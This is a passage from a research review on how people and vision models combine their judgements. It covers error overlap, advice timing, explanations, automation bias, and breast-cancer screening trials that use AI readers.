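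The same point complicates the finding that people took more advice from human-like aids. At the lower level of accuracy, a human-like aid was wrong exactly where most people were wrong, so its answer always matched the majority's. People who disagreed with it were in the minority and may have slipped or been unsure. Many of the corrections from aids with opposite errors came on questions that mislead most people, who may have felt sure of their wrong answers. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions prompting more changes than others. But a misleading photograph may make people resist the right answer and readily accept the wrong one, and a single adjustment for that question would not capture both effects.

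Steyvers and Kumar note that simulated aids often leave out the correlation between real models' answers and people's. Here the researchers set the overlap deliberately, but at two extremes, and real vision models fall somewhere in between. The age task also used only 50 photographs. People working alone were most accurate on that task, and they were 11 points less likely to take opposing advice on it than on the reoffending task. People may resist advice more when they feel able to judge the images themselves.

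### How strange errors affect trust

The case for human-like errors depends on the assumption that absurd mistakes make people less willing to follow a model's good advice. Such mistakes do seem to lower people's opinion of the model. In the same experiment, the aids were equally accurate, but people rated those with opposite errors as about six percentage points less accurate than the human-like ones, and as less useful and less predictable. Papenmeier, Kern and Hienert (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, had 225 people use three fictitious classifiers that were each right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on easy cases, one on difficult cases and one on impossible cases. People judged the one that failed on easy cases to be less accurate.

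People do not readily forgive human-like errors either. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 people watched image sequences of railway tracks in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. They rated its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. Most of the drop therefore came from missing anyone at all. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the rating was only about 70.

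The ratings also reflected how much danger the missed person was in, although a video had told participants that the AI could not assess danger. The average rating was 36 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. Someone checking a vision model may likewise judge it by how serious its mistakes are rather than how many it makes. But these participants had the original image beside the highlighted one and were looking for mistakes, so the ratings don't show whether people would notice the same errors while doing another job.

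People who think less of a tool do not always use it less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

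Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy errors to do more harm. They suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in unfamiliar ways if they can learn where it fails, as they accept a calculator that is good only at arithmetic. In their experiment, both error patterns were about equally easy to spot. The tool produced diagrams rather than classifying images. People also bid before seeing its output, so the result concerns their willingness to use a tool, not their ability to catch its mistakes.

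The decision-aid experiment gives more direct evidence on whether strange errors make people reject good advice. People took 36% of the correct advice that contradicted their own answer from aids with opposite errors, and 37% from aids with random errors. Making the errors stranger than random therefore hardly reduced how much good advice people took, even though it lowered their ratings of the aid. Trust probably matters, but its effect here is much weaker than in the formal model of Amin and colleagues, where each disagreement on an image the person feels sure about makes them less likely to follow advice on other images.

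### Advice on screen from the start

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues always had people answer before they saw the model's advice, which may have helped them notice the model's errors. People who see the model's answer first may never form their own answer to compare it with.

The most encouraging result nevertheless comes from a study that showed people the advice and the image together. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For three quarters of the images, a grid beside the photograph showed the probability a neural network assigned to each category, with darker shades for higher probabilities. Each person worked with one of three versions of the network: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate.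 After every image, they saw the correct answer.

All three versions of the model made people more accurate, including the one that was less accurate than they were. People who simply copied that version would not have improved. The teams' accuracy also came close to the share of cases in which either the person or the model was right.

The researchers give three reasons for this success. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. They had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them reconsider it. They also learned from the feedback when the network was reliable. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get such feedback. A border guard comparing a face with a passport photograph, for example, may never learn whether the decision was right. The shaded grid may also have helped, because it showed the network's second and third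 choices and its confidence.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also conclude that people showed no automation bias, because their accuracy differed from what always following the network would have given them. This is convincing for the weakest network, which people clearly outperformed. With the other two, people's accuracy was close to the network's own, so they could have mostly copied it and scored about the same. We can't calculate s and t because the advice was on screen from the start, and people gave no answers before seeing it.

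### Advice only after a conflicting answer

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, directly tested the order in which people answer and see advice. They asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the network's answer beside the faces, and 40 by answering alone first and then seeing the network's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

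The third arrangement has all the data the formula needs. People's first answers were right on about 88.3% of the pairs. Per 1,000 pairs, only the person was wrong on about 98, only the model on about 56, and both on about 19. This gives a κ of about 0.12, so the errors were nearly independent. At least one of the two was right on 98.1% of the pairs.

People switched to the network's answer 16% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them and 59% of the time when it rightly did. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the network's 92.5%. At the same rates, the team in the running example would classify 710 + 90 × 0.84 + 140 × 0.59 ≈ 868 images correctly, or 86.8%, which is also higher than the model's accuracy.

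This shows that ordinary people can use a more accurate model's advice without falling below the model's accuracy, but the evidence for a gain is weak. The margin was only 0.7 points, and the network was wrong on nine of the 120 pairs. Across all participants, the network contradicted a right answer only about 190 times, and people switched to the network's answer in about 31 of those cases.

The network made 75 errors per 1,000 pairs, and 28 of them remained in the final answers. In 19 of those 28, the person had made the same error before seeing any advice, and in the other nine the person abandoned a right answer after seeing the network's. Teaching people to resist wrong advice could have prevented at most those nine, whereas a network whose errors overlapped less with people's would have reduced the 19.

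| Per 1,000 face pairs | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network's errors that stood | 21 | 28 |
| Right network answers that people did not adopt | 56 | 40 |
| Team's accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The two arrangements did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but surprisingly, more of the network's errors went uncorrected when people answered first. This may be because a person who had made the same mistake as the network got no advice and could not change their answer. When the wrong answer appeared beside the faces, some people who would have made the same mistake alone may have looked harder and rejected it.

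Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying the advice can reduce overreliance, their term for accepting wrong advice. People who saw delayed advice did accept wrong advice less often, but they had all already disagreed with the network, so they were bound to be harder to persuade. Among all participants, people agreed with the network more often when they answered first. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that answering first protects people from a model's errors.

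Letting people choose when to see advice did not improve accuracy either. In another experiment, 80 people could ask for the network's answer and did so on 27% of the pairs. They followed the answer more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were undecided. They did better when the advice they requested was right, but missed useful corrections when they did not ask.

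In a further experiment, 77 people always saw the network's answer and could ask for the network's similarity score for the two faces. They asked on 20% of the pairs where the network was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so their doubts had some basis. But when people requested the score, they tended to reject the network's answer and were less accurate than when they did not request it, mainly because they rejected right answers.

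Steyvers and Kumar cite other research on timing, some of which found that people did better when they answered alone first and some of which found no difference. They also describe evidence that people detect more of an AI's errors when they have more time to look at its prediction. If so, the time a person spends on the image may matter more than whether the model's answer comes before or after theirs.

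### Explanations and wrong labels

Explanations might help people notice errors by showing why the model chose its answer. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested this in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. People saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. The photographs came from ImageNet and a collection covering 200 bird species.

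One group saw no explanation. The other groups also saw training images that the classifier scored as similar to the photograph. For some of these groups, the display marked the matching parts, such as the two birds' heads. The experiment used two matching methods and tested each classifier with and without the marks.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected, ImageNet | Right labels accepted, ImageNet | Wrong labels rejected, birds | Right labels accepted, birds |
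|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Similar images, simple search | 56% | 95% | 33% | 96% |
| Similar images, first matching method | 60% | 95% | 35% | 93% |
| The same with matching parts marked | 63% | 94% | 50% | 85% |
| Similar images, second matching method | 59% | 96% | 39% | 93% |
| The same with matching parts marked | 60% | 95% | 53% | 86% |

On ImageNet, people rejected wrong labels most often when they were given no explanation. Showing people similar images seems to have made the label more convincing, whether it was right or wrong. Even a wrong label comes with images that look something like the photograph, and people may take the resemblance as proof that the label is correct.

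On birds, people rejected 50% to 53% of the wrong labels when the explanation marked parts of the image and 41% when there was no explanation, but most of this difference comes from the classifier without explanations being more overconfident. It was at least 75% confident in 39% of its errors, against 6% to 8% for the classifiers with marked parts, and people seldom reject a label when the classifier is so confident. When the classifiers were moderately confident, people rejected 49% of the wrong labels without an explanation and 47% or 51% with marked parts. Comparing labels at similar confidence corrects for the difference only roughly, because the classifiers work differently and the same confidence may not mean an equally hard image.

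A fairer test compares the same matching method with and without the marks. On birds, with both methods, the marks led people to reject about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels and seven or eight points more of the right ones. The marks thus made people more suspicious in general, but especially of wrong labels. On ImageNet, the marks made a difference of only one to three points.

Few people can name 200 species of bird, so most participants could not have identified the birds themselves. Nearly all of the model's errors are then shared errors in the strict sense, yet people still caught up to half of them. Checking a proposed label is easier than producing one, because the person can compare the photograph with examples of the species. But a person who rejects a wrong label may still not know the right one, so these figures cannot be used directly in the formula.

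Showing people alternatives to an AI's label can make them less likely to accept it. In *PCNN* (2023), people who saw examples only of the species the AI had chosen accepted up to 85% of its labels. When they saw examples of several likely species, they accepted 65%, but they still correctly rejected only 49% of the wrong labels, which is about chance level.

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) let people choose which parts of a bird the classifier compared. In one case, this exposed an error by changing the label from indigo bunting to the more similar lazuli bunting, which encouraged people to reject the first label. In another, the classifier had correctly identified a rufous hummingbird, but comparing different parts changed the label to "Anna hummingbird" and made people more likely to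 reject the right answer. For one chipping sparrow, people's choices led the classifier to give four different sparrow labels, all of them wrong.

Wrong explanations can be worse than no explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations lowered the team's accuracy and left people less able to do the task alone afterwards. A person who learns a false rule from the model may therefore start making the model's errors even without its advice, which would increase the errors they share.

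*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the most recent test of different displays, found the same limit. An AI that combined several kinds of data gave people one overall recommendation. Some people also saw a separate recommendation for each kind of data, some saw explanations, and some saw both. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the overall recommendation alone and in 66.9% with both additions. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not change how well they told right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so following the AI every time would have been at least 11 points more accurate. Displays that raise s and t together can reduce this loss, but they cannot make the team more accurate than the AI.

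## What medical image reading shows

Breast screening provides an unusually full record of how people and a vision model judge the same images, because radiologists often judge an image without seeing the model's answer, and later tests show who was right. Models find cancers that radiologists miss, and in a large randomised trial, screening with a model detected more cancers than screening without one. But panels settling disagreements dismissed many cancers that only the model had flagged, and in experiments radiologists often accepted a model's wrong suggestions.

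In many European screening programmes, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either suspects cancer, a panel of two or more readers usually decides whether to recall her for further tests. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers flag, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. An interval cancer is one found after a clear result but before the next screening.

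### Who finds which cancers

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and a commercial model called Transpara separately read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. A panel reviewed every case that any of the three flagged. The published totals show how much the flags overlapped.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Breast cancer found | No breast cancer found |
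|---|---|---|---|
| The model and at least one radiologist | 362 | 92 | 270 |
| Only the model | 861 | 10 | 851 |
| Only one or both radiologists | 1,041 | 13 | 1,028 |
| Nobody | 13,092 | Not known | Not known |

A cancer that only the model flagged is a human-only error, and a false alarm that only the model raised is a model-only error. If we treat the two radiologists as one person and assume nobody missed a cancer in the last row, there were 1,038 human-only errors, 864 model-only errors and 270 shared errors. κ is then about 0.15, close to the 0.12 for people and a network comparing faces.

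Nearly all of these errors are false alarms, so this κ is weak evidence about missed cancers. The radiologists found 105 cancers between them, and adding the model brought the total to 115. The model alone found 102, while an average radiologist alone found about 88.

The cancers each side missed also differed in type. Nine of the ten that only the model found were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 that the model missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but comparing only how many cancers each side missed could overlook a difference that matters to patients.

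Counting the cancers that both radiologists and the model missed requires other tests or years of follow-up. The Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. An examination counted as positive if the model's score for it was among the highest 3%. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers in survivors' other breast, including some that only ultrasound or other tests revealed. For women with cancer, both studies report all four outcomes: detection by both the radiologists and the model, by the radiologists only, by the model only, and by neither.

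| Outcome | Norwegian screening | Breast cancer survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the cancer | 4,871 | 205 |
| Only the model found it (human-only error) | 344 | 66 |
| Only radiologists found it (model-only error) | 1,106 | 38 |
| Neither found it (shared error) | 1,468 | 145 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 599 | 85 |
| κ | 0.55 | 0.54 |

These κ values are higher than any reported so far between people and models on photographs, but they may exaggerate how similarly radiologists and models read mammograms. Some cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, and some interval cancers may not have existed yet, so radiologists and models would both have missed them however they read the image. If 1,000 of the 1,468 shared errors in Norway were cancers like these, κ for the remaining cancers would be only 0.28.

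False alarms overlap much less. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reported a comparison in which radiologists and a model each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, with an overlap of only 13%. In the German study, the radiologist and the model both raised a false alarm in 13% of the cases where at least one did. Agreement between them is therefore informative. A quarter of the German cases that both flagged were cancers, compared with about 1% of those that only one flagged.

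### What panels do when the model disagrees

A panel that sees the disagreements must still decide which reading to accept. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues followed 5,489 flagged examinations from among 54,991 Swedish women. Two radiologists and a model had read each examination independently.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
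|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| Both radiologists but not the model | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| The model and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

Panels recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the examination as when only the model had, yet they found fewer cancers among the women recalled after a radiologist's flag. They also gave more weight to flags from two radiologists than to flags from one radiologist and the model. But only 1.4% of the examinations that both radiologists flagged without the model led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 9.7% of those that one radiologist and the model flagged. Two radiologists often raise the same false alarm, so after one has flagged an examination, a flag from the model is better evidence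 of cancer than a flag from the second radiologist.

Among the women whom panels recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the model had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist. But the panels recalled so few of the model's cases that they may have picked only the most obvious ones. Across all flags, whether or not the panels recalled the women, the model's yield was only about twice as high (1.0% against 0.5%). These counts don't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 model-only flags that the panels dismissed.

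*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a Scottish evaluation that recorded why readers dismiss a model's flags. Reviewers re-examined 1,345 examinations that routine reading had cleared but the model had flagged. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. A panel had already discussed and dismissed four of the 11 before anyone saw the model's result, and the flag led readers to reconsider.

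In 54% of the cases they dismissed, the reviewers saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, the area the model had marked looked benign. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. They recalled 0.8% of the women in those cases, compared with 17% when the review took one to two minutes. Reviewers spend longer on images that worry them, so this difference does not mean that longer reviews would have found more cancers.

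The clearest evidence of lost cancers comes from two British studies in the same research programme. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 115,973 women to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's model. Before any panel decision, the reader and the model together caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that two human readers had caught. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers working in pairs then settled the cases from two screening centres that needed a panel decision.

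Their study included 371 cancers that routine screening had not found. These were found later, either between screenings (interval cancers) or at the next screening three years later.

| | Two people | One person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Later cancers recalled after the panel's decision | 21 | 31 |
| Sensitivity for all cancers before the panel | 55.7% | 65.4% |
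| Sensitivity for all cancers after the panel | 48.0% | 49.2% |

Before the panels met, using the model instead of a second person raised sensitivity by almost ten percentage points. After they met, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The model's errors differed enough from people's errors to make a gain possible, but the panels lost most of it.

The panels overruled the model on 93 cancers it had flagged. For 84 of these, experts had marked where the cancer was or later appeared. The model had marked only the right place in 24 cases, the right place along with other areas in 20, and only the wrong place in 36. In those 36 cases, the readers could reasonably reject what they saw. In the other four, the women had more than one cancer and the model had located only one. Three quarters of the 93 cases came with earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare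 but the model did not use.

The panels also rejected 2,307 of the model's false alarms, so 96% of these 2,400 overrulings were right, more than enough to improve on the model's accuracy. But accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad. If missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, these overrulings did more harm than good. This assumes that recalling the 93 women would have led doctors to their cancers, which is doubtful where the model marked the wrong place.

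Panels also dismiss people's suspicions. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 26.1% of interval cancers had gone to a panel at the previous screening, and doctors had investigated about half of those further without finding cancer. But in the British study, panels kept 41% of the flagged cases in which cancer was diagnosed later when two people had read the images, and only 25% when one reader was the model. The model may have flagged subtler cancers, so distrust of it may not explain the whole difference.

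### The Swedish randomised trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to screening with or without a model, which none of the studies above did. For half of the women, two radiologists read each examination without AI. For the other half, the model first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The radiologists could also see the model's output. The trial thus combined two of the four arrangements described earlier, since the model both allocated the work and advised the radiologists.

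| | With the model | Two radiologists without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the model, but that difference was not significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to test whether reading with the model was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. Lehnen and colleagues note that using the model also cut the screen-reading workload by 44%.

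The increase in sensitivity comes mostly from additional cancers found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply roughly 338 cancers found at screening with the model and 262 without it, and roughly 82 interval cancers (those found between screenings) with the model and 93 without it. The model group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining difference of about 65 may be chance, and some may be cancers that the group without the model will find at its next screening. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

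The trial is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, because randomisation makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the result. It does not show that error diversity caused the gain, for several reasons:

- The model sent the riskiest examinations to two radiologists, who may have looked harder because they knew cancer was more likely.
- A high score may have made radiologists more willing to recall a woman. In the trial's interim results, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, the recall rate was 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without.
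- With less to read, radiologists may have had more time or energy for each difficult case.

A model could have some of these effects even if it missed exactly the same cancers as radiologists, for example by prompting them to look twice at images they would otherwise have passed too quickly. The published comparison also omits what the radiologists would have decided alone, so it cannot be used to estimate s and t, the rates at which people accept wrong and right advice.

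The German study by Lehnen and colleagues helps fill this gap. According to the manufacturer, it used the same algorithm as the Swedish trial, and the radiologists first read the images without seeing the model's results. The model alone found ten cancers, which makes it plausible that differences between human and model errors contributed to the Swedish gain, but this finding cannot show how much.

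### When the model's suggestion is wrong

*Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

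The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the most experienced group therefore chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

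Some radiologists might have chosen the wrong category without any suggestion, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how many right answers they gave up. BI-RADS also has several categories, and moving from one high category to the next may not change the patient's care. Still, a fall of 35 to 60 points is hard to explain unless the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists.

The same review describes similar results for other images. Clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. In pathology, a model improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept its wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the premise that person and model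 will catch each other's errors.

People can also change their confidence without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained the changes they made after seeing a model's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the model more than their own first judgement. If the radiologist and the model have made the same error, this reassurance makes the error even less likely to be noticed.

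### When radiologists reject or ignore the model

Radiologists reject much of a model's advice in ordinary practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 German women, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read by at least one radiologist using a model. When a radiologist cleared an examination that the model had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some.

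Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. After statistical adjustment, screening with the model found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the model, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It still shows that showing radiologists the model's advice only after they give a conflicting answer can correct many errors that the model does not share.

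A model may help less when using it is optional. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists could use a fracture-detection model as they saw fit. They missed 57 fractures that the model had found, and found 37 that it had missed. The model's accuracy was 94.1% and theirs was 93.4%. At least one of the two found each of the 567 confirmed fractures, so the study probably did not capture fractures that both missed. It is also unclear whether radiologists rejected the model's findings on the 57 fractures they missed or never looked at those findings.

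How often a radiologist should accept a model's advice depends on the radiologist's experience. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that when a model and readers in Singapore disagreed, the model was right in 67% of cases with junior trainees, 63% with senior trainees and 55% with consultants. A junior trainee who always deferred to the model would become much more accurate, while a consultant who did so would gain little overall and lose many correct answers. Seeing the model's output raised agreement with it only slightly in all three groups, even among trainees, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

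### Why rare disease makes errors harder to notice

A radiologist can inspect the mark a model leaves on a false alarm, but a cancer the model misses is unmarked, and the examination looks like the many normal ones around it. If the radiologist also misses the cancer, the woman receives a clear result, and the error may not be discovered for months or years. The people who did well with a model's help on noisy photographs were told the correct answer after every image, which is not possible in screening.

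In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the model tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal, and radiologists found only 20 cancers among them, or one in about 7,700. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, a radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading such examinations to find one cancer. Radiologists spent 43% less time on these examinations than on the others. This is sensible if the tag is nearly always right, but it also gives them less chance of noticing when the tag is wrong.

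How rare cancer is also affects how readily people suspect it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 examinations from ordinary screening, half of them from women with cancer. They did this with and without a model, and a panel discussion followed.

| | Cancers detected, out of 379 | Healthy women cleared, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
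| Reader study without the model | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Reader study with the model | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |

Reading the same images, the study's readers found 75 more cancers than the original readers had in screening. They also raised 118 more false alarms, so they were mostly quicker to suspect cancer, not better at telling it from healthy tissue. Laboratory studies with many cancers may therefore overestimate how many of a model's misses radiologists would catch in ordinary screening, where they expect nearly every image to be normal.

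The model in this study was set to flag about as many cases as radiologists do in ordinary screening, and it made the readers less likely to suspect cancer. With it, they found 16 cancers they had missed on their own, but missed 39 they had found. They also cleared 71 more healthy women, so their accuracy on this set rose from 74% to 80% even though they detected 23 fewer cancers.

Reading images separately from the model protects radiologists from being reassured by it, because they don't know when it found no cancer. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, radiologists reading this way found 13 cancers that the model missed. But two radiologists had to read all 15,356 examinations, or about 1,200 for each of those cancers.

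## Whether people still add accuracy when the model is better

People can still correct a model that is more accurate than they are. But as the model improves, it makes fewer errors for them to correct and gives more right answers that they might wrongly overrule. The best models match or outperform people on some image tests, while people are far ahead on others. In experiments on many kinds of task, human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

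### Fewer errors among more disagreements

Suppose the person from the running example, who gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, works with a model that gets only 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 images, only the model is wrong on 16, and only the person is wrong on 196. The person is right on 80% of the model's errors, the same share as with a weaker model. But those 16 images are among 212 on which exactly one of them is right. Always following the model gives the right answer on 196 of the 212, or 92.5%, so a rule for combining their answers must do better than that on these images to beat the model.

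| Model's accuracy | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong | Right picks needed to beat the model | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 120 | 170 | more than 59% | 12 points |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | more than 69% | 8 points |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | more than 83% | 4 points |
| 98% | 16 | 196 | more than 92% | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | more than 96% | 0.8 points |

κ is 0 in every row, so the gain shrinks only because the accuracies move apart, which is also why Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs did best within a limited band of accuracy differences. A gain of 1.6 points would still remove four fifths of the errors of a model that is 98% accurate, which could matter a great deal if each error is costly.

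People who weigh the advice themselves would find it hard to improve on the model's accuracy. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people took opposing advice 16% of the time when it was wrong and 59% of the time when it was right. At those rates, the person working with the 98% model would catch 13 of its 16 correctable errors but wrongly overrule it on about 80 images. The team would be right on about 91% of the images, 11 points better than the person alone and almost 7 points worse than the model alone. People might follow a 98% model more readily than they followed the network in that experiment, but they would then probably catch fewer of its errors too.

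A person who is less accurate than the model on average can still help if they are more accurate on some set of images that the team can pick out in advance. Suppose the model makes 20 errors on 1,000 images, and the team gives a person the 40 images on which the model is least confident. If these include 15 of the errors, the model would have been right on 25 of the 40. A person who is right on 80% of them gets 32 right, which raises the team's accuracy from 98% to 98.7% while the person looks at only 4% of the images. If the same images are also hard for people and the person gets only 24 right, the team gets one fewer image right than the model alone. The accuracy gap on the other 960 images doesn't matter, because the model classifies those alone. The Swedish screening trial similarly assigned a second reader only to examinations with high risk scores.

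### Where vision models stand against people

*LAION-C* gives the clearest sign that models have caught up on distorted images. It uses six distortions, each at five strengths, that were meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred and noisy pictures. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. In the laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories, giving 11,400 answers.

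The best model was far more accurate than the best person on pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes, or divided into a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Their accuracy was close on the other three distortions, and people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion. Only a few years earlier, people had been far more accurate than models on distorted images.

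These comparisons use the best of 19 people and the best of dozens of models for each distortion, but a real team usually has one ordinary person and one model. An ordinary person would be further behind on the distortions where models lead. Combining the two looks more promising where they are about equally accurate, because their errors overlap only partly, but the study did not test any combination.

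People's remaining lead on such images may not last. When the researchers trained one large model on pictures with these distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics. They did this to check that the pictures still contained enough information to classify, and they advise against using the test for ordinary training. Still, the gains suggest that developers can remove a human advantage once they have enough examples of the images that models misclassify.

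People still have a large lead on *GestaltBench*, whose pictures contain hidden targets, such as a phrase concealed in a landscape or an animal suggested by a few black patches. Across twelve families of such tasks, seven people averaged 66%, the best of 11 vision-language models scored 30%, and the average model scored 19%. The models did much better at recognising animals in ordinary photographs, averaging 78%. The researchers also built a website test for telling people from bots. People solved 66% of its 16 challenges, while three models averaged 21%.

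The benchmark somewhat favours people, because its makers removed pictures whose targets people could not recognise. A model also gets no credit for describing only the visible scene, so some failures may come from not searching for a second picture rather than from being unable to detect it. Still, the gap is so wide that the person is now the member who is hard to improve on. If errors were independent, then out of 1,000 pictures, only the best model would be right on about 100 and only the person on about 467. To beat the person alone, the pair would have to choose the right member on more than 82% of those pictures.

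On the more ordinary images in *HumanVQA*, by contrast, the best model did much better than people. An organisation therefore can't infer from general progress in AI whether people or the model will do better on its own images.

### What experiments with teams found

The broadest evidence on teams is a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary between participants, with a correction for small samples. A negative value here means the team did worse than its better member.

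| Results included | Number of results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than people alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Tasks with images | 164 | +0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |

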